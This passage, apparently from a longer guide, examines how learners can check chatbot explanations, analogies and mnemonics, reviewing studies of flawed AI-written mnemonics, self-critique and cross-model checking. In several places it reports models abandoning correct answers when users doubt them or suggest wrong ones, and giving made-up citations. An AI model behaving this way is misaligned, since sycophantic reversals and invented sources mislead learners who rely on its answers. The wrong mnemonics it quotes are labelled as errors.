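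Asking where an analogy fails is worthwhile because the reply may contain specific claims about the target. If the chatbot says that a cut pipe spills water whereas a cut wire stops the current, the student can look up the claim about circuits. She probably wouldn't have thought of it herself, since nothing about pipes suggests it.

If a learner asks an AI where its analogy breaks down, she will get a list of limits whether the analogy is good or bad, so she can't judge the analogy by whether she gets a list. Some of the limits may be true but useless. For example, electric current isn't wet, but wetness is an attribute rather than a relation, and on Gentner's account nobody would have carried it over anyway. A few such differences could make her think she has dealt with the analogy's weaknesses. To pick out the limits that matter, she needs to know which relations fail in the target, which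 is what she was asking.

The same model also answers both questions. If a chatbot has learned the diffusion story about osmosis, it may readily point out that molecules, unlike people, don't choose where to go, but it is unlikely to add that the doorway analogy gives the wrong cause for the flow. Results from Shao and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a model can find the faults in its own analogies. GPT-4o made just as many faulty analogies after they described its typical faults to it, and it was little better than chance at choosing among its own attempts. They didn't ask it to list the limits of a finished analogy, though, and a newer model might be much better at this.

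A different model may be a better critic. Noviello and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge GPT-4o's analogies, along with three that they had deliberately made bad. Its four-point ratings agreed moderately with the educators'. When they reduced the ratings to adequate or inadequate, the agreement was perfect for coverage and strong for the correspondences. However, the test included only about a dozen analogies, and two models trained on the same textbooks could share a mistake. Barakat and Kochmar found that Claude matched people's judgements more closely when ranking analogies for the same concept than when scoring them. A student might therefore do better to ask a model which of two analogies is more accurate than whether one of them is right, although both may be wrong.

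Even a correct warning may not be enough. Spiro and colleagues recommend that teachers point out an analogy's pitfalls, but they also report that students tend to forget the warnings and keep the analogy. The medical students could easily have said that blood vessels, unlike household pipes, are flexible, but they needed to work out how this affects blood flow.

A student can ask a question that is harder to answer with a harmless difference, such as what the analogy predicts for two resistors in parallel, and then look up what really happens. She can also go through the textbook's account of the concept and look for each part's counterpart in the analogy, which she can do without already understanding the concept. A pupil who did this for the immune response would have found no counterpart for the cells that recognise an invader, and would have known to go back to the textbook for them.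 This check would not have helped the biology student with the doorway analogy, because the water, the membrane and the two sides all have counterparts and the mistake is in how they are related.

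## Mnemonics that are easy to remember and may be wrong

A mnemonic should be the easiest kind of help for a novice to test, because anyone can cover a page and try to recall what was on it. A learner had to know how circuits behave to judge the water analogy.

In *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*, three of the 15 interviewees had asked ChatGPT for mnemonics, flash cards or analogies, and found that the quality varied. A student who remembers such a mnemonic a week later knows that it helps her remember, but not whether the fact it encodes is correct.

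### Two sentences about the planets

Suppose a student knows the names of the eight planets but not their order from the Sun. She asks a chatbot for a mnemonic and gets "My Very Educated Mother Just Served Us Noodles", whose initials give the correct order: Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. Her friend asks the same question and gets "My Very Educated Mother Just Understood Some Nonsense", which wrongly puts Uranus before Saturn.

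Both sentences are grammatical, a little silly and contain an initial for every planet, so neither student can find a mistake by checking her sentence alone. A week later, each recites her sentence and writes out eight planets. Students pass a recall test equally often with right and wrong mnemonics, so neither can tell from passing whether her order is right. The eight initials can be arranged in 20,160 orders, and a student could memorise a sentence for any of them.

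The friend would find her mistake in seconds by checking a list of the planets from a source other than the chatbot. If she asks the same chatbot for a list, it may produce one that fits the mnemonic it has just written, or it may have had the order wrong from the start, so a match would show only that the model was consistent.

Even with the correct sentence, she can't tell whether Mercury or Mars comes first, because two of its words begin with M. An older mnemonic that begins "Men Very Easily Make" avoids this problem by matching the first two letters of each name.

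A mnemonic can also stay easy to remember after the fact it encodes has changed. Many people learned "My Very Educated Mother Just Served Us Nine Pizzas" when Pluto counted as the ninth planet. The International Astronomical Union reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet in 2006, which made the mnemonic outdated but no harder to remember.

### Harbapenems and other real mistakes

Elabd, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Personalized Multimodal Mnemonics With AI*, describe how medical students used GPT-4 to write mnemonics for their courses. When they asked for one about antibiotics that attack the bacterial cell wall, GPT-4 produced "very big purple cats bake happy eggs". The words stood for vancomycin, beta-lactams, penicillins, cephalosporins, bacitracin and "harbapenems".

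The real drugs are called carbapenems, and the model seems to have changed the spelling to "harbapenems" to suit "happy". It also gave no drug for "eggs". A student who had never heard of carbapenems could notice the missing drug, but she would have no reason to doubt the invented name. If she tested herself a week later and wrote "harbapenems", she would mark it correct.

Elabd and colleagues caught this error and concluded that a medical student or professional needs to validate such mnemonics. They don't comment on a mistake in another of their examples, "salty mice bite liver, chilling red blood cells", which is supposed to give the stages of the malaria parasite's life in order. M is for migrating to the liver, B for bursting out of it and L for the liver stages. The parasite goes through its liver stages before it bursts out, so the mnemonic reverses these two steps, as the other one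 reversed Uranus and Saturn. A novice is more likely to spot the malaria error, because she can work out that a parasite is unlikely to leave the liver before it has developed there, whereas the planets' names give no clue to their order.

A recall test *can* reveal a weak cue, as a third example shows. To remember a group of painkillers, the students got "a perfect brew is delightfully aromatic, outstandingly pleasant", in which B stands for ibuprofen. Ibuprofen does belong to the group, but the letter B is a poor reminder of it. A student who tested herself would probably get stuck at "brew" and see that she needed a better cue.

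These examples don't show how common such errors are. Elabd and colleagues report a success rate of 85% on the first attempt and 95% after refinement, but they tried only six topics, and no number of successes out of six gives either figure. Newer models may also make fewer spelling errors of this kind.

### The two links in a keyword mnemonic

With a keyword mnemonic such as the hippo, a student can judge whether the keyword sounds like the term and whether she follows the story that links the keyword to a meaning. But she can't tell whether that meaning is right.

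*A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* prints some poor mnemonics, including one for *complicit*. This mnemonic is based on the word sounding like "compliant" plus "licit", which means legal, and on the idea that people who comply with legal actions are involved in them. It then gives the correct definition, "involved in wrongdoing". The story suggests almost the opposite of that definition, and a careful reader could notice the clash without knowing the word.

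She would have more trouble with *despoiled*, which the researchers include among their high-quality examples. The mnemonic is based on the word sounding like "despite spoiled", and the student is meant to imagine someone spoiling her plans despite her efforts, "leaving you feeling despoiled". To despoil a place is to plunder it, but the mnemonic leaves this out, so a student who relied on it could remember the word for years as a kind of disappointment.

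### What students thought would help them

In the SMART experiment, students' ratings of mnemonics were almost unrelated to how quickly they learned the words. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers collected the ratings.

For three months, a flashcard app asked the 45 students to type the definitions of words. The researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on mnemonics from a vocabulary website's users and used it to write two mnemonics for each word. A student who got the definition wrong saw one of the two and rated it from 1 to 5, and the card came back until she got it right. A student who got the definition right saw both and chose the one she thought would help her learn best. The researchers report 2,684 preferences, made up of 1,693 choices, 389 ratings and 602 counts of the turns a student needed to get a word right.

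They then checked, for each pair of mnemonics, whether students learned faster with the one they preferred. The table leaves out ties.

| Measures compared | Pairs of mnemonics | How often they favoured the same one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings and choices | 80 | 67.5% |
| Ratings and faster learning | 73 | 50.7% |
| Choices and faster learning | 59 | 40.7% |

Guessing would identify the mnemonic that sped up learning about 50% of the time. The students' two kinds of opinion agreed with each other fairly often, but neither did better than guessing. The 40.7% doesn't show that students prefer the worse mnemonic, because with 59 pairs a result that low could easily be chance. The 73 pairs also don't rule out that ratings predict modestly well, picking the better mnemonic perhaps 60% of the time.

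The measure of learning was also rough. The app recorded about three and a half turn counts for each pair of mnemonics, or fewer than two students per mnemonic, so a mnemonic could look better just because a quicker student got it. Most words took only one or two turns, which left little variation for ratings to predict. The correlation of −0.06 also mixes easy words with hard ones, so a student could correctly rate a mnemonic as excellent and still need three turns because the word was difficult. All of these problems would make students look worse at predicting than they are.

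The timing also matters. Students saw a mnemonic only after a mistake, and the app measured how soon they corrected it within the same study session. Students who chose between two mnemonics had just shown that they knew the word, so they were guessing which one would have helped someone who didn't.

A rating can also reflect something other than learning. One mnemonic linked *obtuse* to "abuse", on the grounds that a victim of abuse may be slow to understand. Students had good reason to dislike it, and it got a rating of 1 and no votes, but the student who studied with it learned the word in one turn.

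### Liking other kinds of help

Some of the same researchers later ran a larger and better-controlled test on plans for solving problems instead of mnemonics. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. The 126 participants said which plan they thought would help them more, then worked from one of the two, picked at random. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions. Participants also did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen, so the mismatch between preference and helpfulness wasn't just due to different plans suiting different people.

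In one question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each game, and participants have to find her average number of three-pointers per game. One plan works with totals for all 15 games and divides at the end. The other starts by dividing 345 by 15 to get 23 points a game, subtracts 14 for the free throws and two-pointers, and divides the remaining 9 by 3. Most people preferred the first plan, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer on their first try, while everyone who used the second did. Balepur and colleagues suspect that people preferred the first plan because its method was familiar.

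People also tended to prefer shorter plans. Shorter plans helped somewhat in trivia, but in maths none of the measured features, including length and readability, predicted which plan was better.

The experiment measured whether people solved a question on the spot, which is easier to judge than whether they will remember something next month. If people can barely pick the better plan for solving a question, they are unlikely to be good at picking the mnemonic they will still remember later.

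Studies of feedback from language models have more mixed results. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), learners called the feedback helpful in 312 of 332 responses to an optional survey, but the learning gains were small. *Turning Errors into Successes* found that people who received some form of explanation rated their feedback 0.45 standard deviations more effective than people who saw only the correct answer, though they did not score reliably higher on an immediate test. But people whose tutor had questioned them through their mistakes felt better prepared than those who had read explanations, and they were right, since they scored higher on questions like the ones they had practised.

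Opinions are easy to collect, so researchers often rely on them. *Exploring Automated Keyword Mnemonics Generation with Large Language Models via Overgenerate-and-Rank* (2024) evaluated mnemonics mainly by teachers' and learners' ratings, and it lists the lack of long-term memory tests as a limitation. A student has less reason to rely on her opinion, because she can test her own long-term memory.

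### Testing herself after a delay

When a student has just read a mnemonic, the answer is still fresh in her mind, so almost any mnemonic seems to work. *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* gives this freshness as the reason that predictions of memory made right after studying are inaccurate, and notes that they improve after a delay of even a few minutes.

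In *When Memory and Metamemory Align*, Hughes and Thomas (2022) looked at what people base their predictions on after two days. In their first experiment, students at Tufts University studied 40 pairs of words, half of them loosely related (throne and castle) and half unrelated (allergy and divorce). One group then read the pairs again. A second group thought of a word to link each pair, such as "space" for moon and galaxy, which is similar to making up a mnemonic. The third group took a test in which they saw one word, tried to supply its partner, and then saw the right answer.

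Two days later, all the students saw the first word of each pair, tried to recall the second and predicted whether they would recognise it on a multiple-choice test about five minutes later. The 99 students in the analysis based their predictions largely on whether they had just recalled the word. This was sensible for the related pairs, where recall was a fairly good guide to success on the test (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect). Recall was a much weaker guide for the unrelated pairs (0.16), which are closer to the arbitrary facts that people need mnemonics for. The multiple-choice test may explain part of this, since people can recognise a word they couldn't recall.

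When the students who had made up linking words couldn't recall the second word of a related pair, they still remembered something about studying it 49% of the time, compared with about 30% in the other groups. These memories did not predict success on the test. The biology student may likewise remember that there was a hippo but forget whether the cell swells or shrinks. When she tests herself, she should give herself a point only for recalling the fact.

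How long a learner should wait before testing a mnemonic depends on when she will need it. *Evidence-Based Learning Strategies in Medicine Using AI* describes a study that compared visual mnemonics with lectures for teaching a chemical pathway. The groups scored about the same immediately and a week later, but after three weeks the mnemonic group scored 20% higher. The review also describes a trial of audiovisual mnemonics, in which their advantage over written material grew from 65% immediately to 208% after a month. A student who tests her mnemonics the same evening might discard some that would have helped her in the exam.

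A delayed test can show that a learner remembers a fact, but not that the mnemonic is the reason. To find out whether mnemonics help her, she could toss a coin for each new term, use a mnemonic only if it lands heads, and compare how well she remembers the two sets a few weeks later. She would need a lot of terms, because with ten in each set a difference of one or two could easily be chance. Most students only need to know which facts they have forgotten, so that they can try a different mnemonic for those.

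Testing also helps her learn. In Hughes and Thomas's experiment, students who practised recalling the words got 85% right on the final test, compared with 69% for those who read them twice. Students who thought of linking words did about as well, at 84%. In *The Forward Effect of Delayed Judgments of Learning Is Influenced by Difficulty*, people who predicted, after a delay, how well they would remember earlier lists then recalled 68% of a new list, compared with 52% for people who had restudied the earlier lists.

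This benefit becomes a drawback if the mnemonic is wrong. A student who recites "Just Understood Some Nonsense" every week is practising an order that wrongly puts Uranus before Saturn, and each successful recall will probably fix it more firmly in her memory. The flashcard app protected its users from this by marking their answers against a stored definition that the model hadn't written. A student who checks her answers against the mnemonic itself will mark the wrong order as correct.

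## Checks a learner can run

Unlike the flashcard app's users, a learner who has asked for an explanation has no stored definition to compare it with, so she has to find something else to check it against or do without. She can reread the reply, question the chatbot, ask another one, open the cited sources, look in a textbook, explain the idea in her own words, try it on a problem, or run a calculation. These checks are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, based on how many wrong answers get past them, though the order can change with the question.

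### Looking for contradictions

A learner can look for contradictions by checking whether any two statements in the reply can't both be true. She needs only to understand the words and occasionally do some arithmetic. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how explanations, sources and contradictions affect readers. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", an invented chatbot whose replies the researchers prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity AI. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Participants could open any links Theta gave but could not search for themselves.

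| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation, participants agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. It also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from about 70% to 28%.

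Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap.

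About seven in ten people accepted the wrong answer even when the explanation contradicted itself. A perfectly careful reader would have rejected those three explanations but had no reason to reject the other nine. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so a contradiction is a good reason to doubt a reply, but its absence is only weak evidence that the reply is right.

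### Asking the model whether it is sure

A learner can ask "Are you sure?" without knowing the subject. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked it after each of 200 maths and reasoning answers from several models. The results for three of those models are below.

| Model | Right answers it dropped | Wrong answers it corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 | 7 of 31 |
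| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 | 10 of 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 | 6 of 67 |

All three models corrected fewer than a quarter of their mistakes. With GPT-5.2, a learner who treated a changed answer as a correction would have been misled far more often than helped. "You are wrong!" had a different effect, making Claude drop 93 of its right answers and GPT-5.2 only 30. The successors to all three models may behave differently, and a learner can't easily find out how her own chatbot responds to doubt.

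Some of the computer-engineering students Shoufan and Esmaeil surveyed had run into the same problem. One described a chatbot that went through a series of failed solutions and then started again from the beginning. Another said that when a student supplied a solution, the model would rework the problem that way even if it was wrong. Shoufan and Esmaeil warn that an apology followed by a revised answer can look like a correction when the model has only become more agreeable. The students could report only the false corrections they noticed, so their accounts can't show how many they missed.

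A learner gets even less from suggesting an answer herself. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions, of which it got 119 right. When a follow-up message stated the correct answer, the model corrected 57 of its 81 mistakes (70%). When the message stated a plausible wrong answer, the model abandoned 77 of its 119 right answers (65%). Because the model changed its answer almost as often for a wrong suggestion as for a right one, a student learns almost nothing when it agrees with her.

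Asking for a numerical confidence rating works better with some models. Saadat and Nemzer also asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, then added the rating to its score if the answer was right and subtracted it if wrong. GPT-5.2's total of 8,543 is possible only if its average confidence in its wrong answers was 71 or lower, so a low rating from that model was a useful warning. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795, but it would have scored 13,800 by giving a rating of 100 every time. Its total therefore doesn't show that it was more confident when it was right, though Saadat and Nemzer take it as a sign of this.

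High confidence scores are less useful. In tests reported by *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the one whose stated confidence best matched its results.

A learner can also let the model decline to answer. Tran told Qwen2.5-7B to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident, using questions it had already answered twice, either right both times or wrong both times. It abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong, but also on 62% of those it had got right. Tran counts this as a failure because abstaining corrected none of the errors. It still worked well as a check, since about 43 of the 48 answers the model did give were right. The result comes from one small model,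 and a larger one may behave differently.

### Asking again

Asking the same question again can expose a guess, as it would have with Kalai's birthday, because the answer keeps changing. But an answer that stays the same can still be wrong.

When choosing questions for their survey of engineering students, Deutsch and Oca showed GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions from the Force Concept Inventory and asked each one 100 times in separate conversations. The model answered 11 questions correctly every time, but on two it chose the same wrong answer all 100 times. Asking either of those two questions again would have made a student more certain of the wrong answer.

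Across the whole test, answers that stayed the same when the question was repeated were somewhat more likely to be right. GPT-5.1 was right in 76% of all attempts, and on 11 of the 13 questions (85%) where its answer never changed. Some of its errors may have come from misreading the pictures. A student can avoid that source of error by typing the question out.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers is a weaker sign of correctness on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses runs in which 53 members of a graduate computer-science course asked models the same questions 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time, and 52% of the time when at least 80% of its attempts agreed. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step, was right 58% of the time overall and 72% when its attempts agreed.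 Ding also found that some of the agreement came from the order of the options, so a student with a multiple-choice question should shuffle them before asking again.

Starting a new chat doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked 81 questions it had already got wrong twice, it got none right in a new chat and two right by the fifth turn of the same conversation.

Repetition can still be persuasive. Before their main experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again using follow-up prompts such as "Explain how confident you are in the answer". People gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Some said they were more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times.

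### Asking a different model

A learner can check an answer better by asking a different model than by asking the same one again, provided that the two models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compared majority votes among four models from different developers with votes among repeated answers from one of them. The four-model vote was right on 57% of 30 competition maths problems, compared with 37% for the single model. Wrong answers to such problems tend to vary, so two models that are both wrong will rarely give the same number.

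Models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when there is an attractive misconception. In Liu's tests, all four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the 60 competition maths problems, 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions from a broad multiple-choice exam. An explanation of osmosis is closer to the science questions than to the maths problems, because both models may have learned the same misconception about diffusion.

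*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap in 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas picking randomly among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, so a student who switches from one excellent chatbot to another may get a less independent second opinion than she expects. Using chatbots from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

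Suppose a second model also misses half the questions the first model gets wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer to 60% of those, it will endorse 30% of the first model's mistakes. The figure could be higher in a specialised subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model (90.5%).

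More recent evidence suggests that the choice of model matters. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten tests. They found that the pairs whose writing had the least underlying structure in common shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs, after subtracting the overlap expected by chance. They measured shared structure by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. A learner can't measure this herself, and two replies may look quite different to her even when the models make the same errors.

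Models can also agree on a judgement that people would reject. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models sorted 100 examples of pupils' difficulties in maths. Their agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but their agreement with a human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60.

The learner should ask the second model her original question without showing it the first reply. In Liu's study, each model solved the problem without seeing the others' answers. The weakest selection method in the comparison was having a model score its own candidate answers. Disagreement is the most useful result because it means at least one model is wrong and gives her a specific claim to look up.

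### Opening the sources

A citation points the learner to something the chatbot didn't write. She has to open the source, find the sentence meant to support the claim and understand it well enough to tell whether it does. If the source doesn't exist, she will find out quickly. Citations to wrong or non-existent sources made up nearly a quarter of the problems that Shoufan and Esmaeil's students described.

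In the Theta experiment, sources were the only addition that reduced agreement with wrong answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, despite having four opportunities. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time and agreed with the wrong answer 63% of the time. People who had sources but didn't open them got it right 24% of the time. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with.

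Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used sources that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so their experiment doesn't show how readers cope with bad ones. Many participants also said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, but a student who counts citations without opening them hasn't checked whether they support the answer.

The chatbot also chose which sources to cite, so they may contain the same mistake. Shoufan and Esmaeil recommend teaching students *lateral reading*, which means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about it and its publisher, but they don't test this advice. Lateral reading should help a novice who can't judge a page about membranes but can find out whether a university or a supplement company published it, though it won't protect her from a mistake that reputable publishers repeat.

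For some of these checks, the experiments give figures for both right and wrong answers, so a rough comparison is possible. The last column divides the figure for right answers by the figure for wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means the check is worthless, and a ratio below 1 means it is misleading.

| Check | Right answers that passed | Wrong answers that passed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A careful reader finds no contradiction (Theta's explanations) | 100% | 75% | 1.3 |
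| The answer survives "Are you sure?" (Gemini 3 Pro) | 99% | at most 77% | at least 1.3 |
| The answer survives "Are you sure?" (GPT-5.2) | 46% | at most 91% | at least 0.5 |
| At least 80% of 50 attempts agree (GPT-4.1, graduate science) | 83% | 71% | 1.2 |
| The model answers when it may abstain (Qwen2.5-7B) | 38% | 6% | 6 |
| The reader still agrees after opening a source (Theta) | 82% | 63% | 1.3 |

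The figures for "Are you sure?" are limits because a model may have swapped one wrong answer for another, and that change would have alerted the learner. The rows come from different models and questions, so small differences between them are not meaningful. But most of the ratios are close to 1, and the exception comes from a small model that refused to answer most of the questions it had got right.

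### Comparing with a textbook

A textbook is a stronger check because its author didn't write it to support the chatbot's reply. The learner should look up the specific claim, not just the topic. If she opens a biology textbook at "osmosis" and sees a membrane, some salt and an arrow pointing the right way, she may think this confirms everything the chatbot said. To check the cause, she has to find the sentence that explains *why* the water moves and compare it with the chatbot's. She needs enough vocabulary to recognise the same claim in different words.

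A learner can catch a wrong answer by checking it against a textbook if the book is right about the claim and she reads it correctly, but not if the book contains the same mistake, as many do about osmosis and p-values. A more advanced textbook may correct a simplification found in an introductory one, but it will also be harder for her to read.

The main weakness of this check is that people don't use it. The statistics learners had an online textbook available throughout, but they reported only about 15% of their chatbot's errors.

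Some students may prefer to paste a passage into the chat and ask the chatbot to reconsider. Tran's experiments suggest that this works if the passage states the answer. Across four small and medium-sized open models, a single sentence containing the answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent mistakes, while the best-matching sentence without it corrected 2% to 12%. A sentence on the right topic that didn't contain the answer could also make a model abandon right answers, in up to 70% of cases. The student therefore has to find a sentence that states the answer first, and she can then compare it with the chatbot's reply herself.

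### Explaining it back

A learner can check an explanation by explaining the material to herself, which psychologists call *self-explanation*. She closes the chat and writes out the idea step by step in her own words, giving a reason for each step. If she is studying osmosis and can't say why water moves towards the salt, she has found a gap in either her understanding or the chatbot's explanation, and she can reread the reply to see which.

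Explaining something back is a good check on whether the learner has followed it, but a poor check on whether it is true. She can do it in any subject without outside knowledge, but a wrong explanation passes whenever it is coherent and she has understood it. The diffusion story is easy to explain back, which is one reason textbooks still print it. Someone who believes that a moving object has force stored in it can also give a fluent account of a golf ball slowing down.

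Trying to explain an idea may lower the learner's confidence without identifying the mistake, as with the zipper. A sentence she can't finish is more informative because it shows her what to look up.

A learner can test an AI explanation by explaining it to a classmate who keeps asking "why?" This would be more useful than asking the chatbot to mark her account, because the chatbot may repeat its mistake or simply agree with her. The classmate can help even if he knows no more than she does, because he has no reason to accept the chatbot's wording. As with a mnemonic, it's better not to mark her account against the chatbot's own reply.

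Explaining an idea back also prepares the learner for a stronger check, which is to work out what the idea predicts. She can't do that until she can state the idea herself.

### Trying it on a problem with a known answer

A learner can test an explanation by working out what it implies for a new case and comparing that with what happens. She needs a case whose outcome she knows from somewhere other than the chatbot, such as an answer key, an experiment or common knowledge. She must also be able to apply the explanation without help.

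Suppose a chatbot tells a learner that a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out. She might test this on a cyclist who stops pedalling. The explanation correctly predicts that the bicycle will slow down, but so does the correct account, in which friction and air resistance slow it, so this test doesn't expose the error. Testing the explanation on the Voyager space probes would expose it, because they left the planets behind decades ago and are still travelling with no engine driving them, although any stored force should have run out long ago.

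Only the probe distinguishes between the two explanations. A novice can't deliberately choose such a probe without knowing the correct explanation, but she can look for cases as unlike the original example as possible. If the chatbot explained force using things that roll and slide on the ground, she can test the explanation on objects in space or on ice. The same approach works for an analogy.

End-of-chapter exercises in a textbook are often better checks than cases a learner invents, because a teacher may have written them to catch common mistakes. With four options per question, a wrong explanation unrelated to the answer will lead her to the right option about a quarter of the time, and to the right option on three questions in a row about once in 64 times if the questions test different things. The exercises won't expose a wrong explanation that gives right answers throughout the first-year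 course, as the diffusion story mostly does.

The learner must apply the explanation to a problem herself. If she asks the chatbot to solve the problem, it may give a right answer that it learned separately, whatever it said in the explanation, and that answer would not support the explanation.

### Running the code or doing the sum

The strongest checks are running a program and repeating a calculation. One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students said that code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, looked correct but didn't work when tested.

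A successful run shows a learner only that the program works for the inputs she tried. Suppose a chatbot writes a program that counts every year divisible by four as a leap year. It gives the right result for 2023, 2024 and even 2000, but the wrong one for 1900, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A student who tests the program only on recent years will find no error. To catch the mistake, she needs to know about 1900 or compare the program's output with a published list of leap years, which she can do without knowing the rule.

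Checking a calculation has a similar limit, because a calculator checks the arithmetic but not the numbers that go into it. One question in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' preliminary study was how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if the first square gets one grain and the number doubles on each square after that. ChatGPT assumed the wrong size for the board, and one participant judged its answer correct until a source revealed the mistake. A standard Go board has 361 points. If a chatbot used the 64 squares of a chessboard instead, a calculator would still confirm its answer of 2⁶³. The learner would also have to look up the size of the board.

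A learner can check a long explanation by splitting it into claims and giving each one the strongest check available, such as a calculator for a percentage, a textbook for a definition or an experiment for a prediction. The remaining claims are usually about causes, and for those she may have nothing better than a textbook.

### Whether someone who can do all this needs a tutor

For some questions, a student who can look up every claim, invent test cases and work through exercises could have learned the material without a chatbot. If checking an explanation of osmosis means reading the whole chapter, she should start with the chapter and ask the chatbot only about the parts she can't follow.

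Often, though, checking a chatbot's explanation is much easier than searching for one would have been. A student who wonders why paper scraps gather in the middle of a stirred glass of water may not know what to look up. If a chatbot mentions a "secondary flow" along the bottom, she can look for that term in a book's index, even if the rest of the explanation is wrong. She still needs the book to check whether the explanation is right.

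The objection also includes work that she would have to do anyway. Someone learning from a textbook should still explain the ideas back to herself and do the exercises, because that is how she finds out whether she has understood them. Using a chatbot mainly adds the time spent looking things up. In the Theta experiment, people spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source and one minute when they didn't. Doubling the time spent on every question would be a heavy burden, but she can look up only the claims that the rest of the explanation depends on and those that later topics will build on.

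The objection is most serious for a complete beginner. She can compare a list or run a program, but she may not understand the textbook's explanation of a cause, and she is unlikely to think of the Voyager probes. She needs someone who knows the subject to supply the problems and their answers, even if the chatbot supplies the explanations.

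## Trusting a tutor instead of checking it

A beginner who can't check an explanation may still be right to believe it. Schoolchildren believe their textbooks about what causes the tides, and nobody expects them to check the evidence first. If a textbook is right 99 times in 100, a pupil who believes all of it gains 99 true beliefs for each false one. If she rejected whatever seemed doubtful, she would mostly reject truths, because she knows far less about the subject than the author.

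Checking still requires trust, since a student who looks up a chatbot's claim in a textbook ends up trusting the textbook. Levy (2024) points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that scientists are in much the same position. A biologist relies on the theory of evolution even if she has no special expertise in it, and co-authors typically can't repeat one another's work.

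Some philosophers hold that people need no evidence about a speaker before they believe him. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, quotes Tyler Burge's principle that a person may accept what she is told and understands "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Goldman does not reject the principle, but he shows how easily facts about the speaker can override it. In his example, a man resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone describe the make and colour of each passing car, and believes the descriptions. When he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, he no longer has any reason to believe the descriptions, even though they sound as good as before.

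Whether a learner should trust a chatbot therefore depends on how reliable it is, and the learner needs a way to find that out without first mastering the subject.

### What a novice can find out about an expert

The philosopher John Hardwig calls a layperson's trust in experts "blind". Goldman wants to show that it needn't be, even when two apparent experts disagree and a novice has to choose between them. He separates *exoteric* statements, which the novice can assess, from *esoteric* ones, which she can't. In a chatbot's explanation of osmosis, the claim that a raisin swells in water is exoteric, because anyone can soak one and see. The claim that water moves because it is less concentrated on the salty side is esoteric to a first-year student.

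Experts' reasoning relies heavily on esoteric statements, so Goldman looks for evidence about the experts themselves. He lists five kinds: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. The same evidence is relevant to whether a student should trust a single chatbot, even though the student isn't choosing between rival experts.

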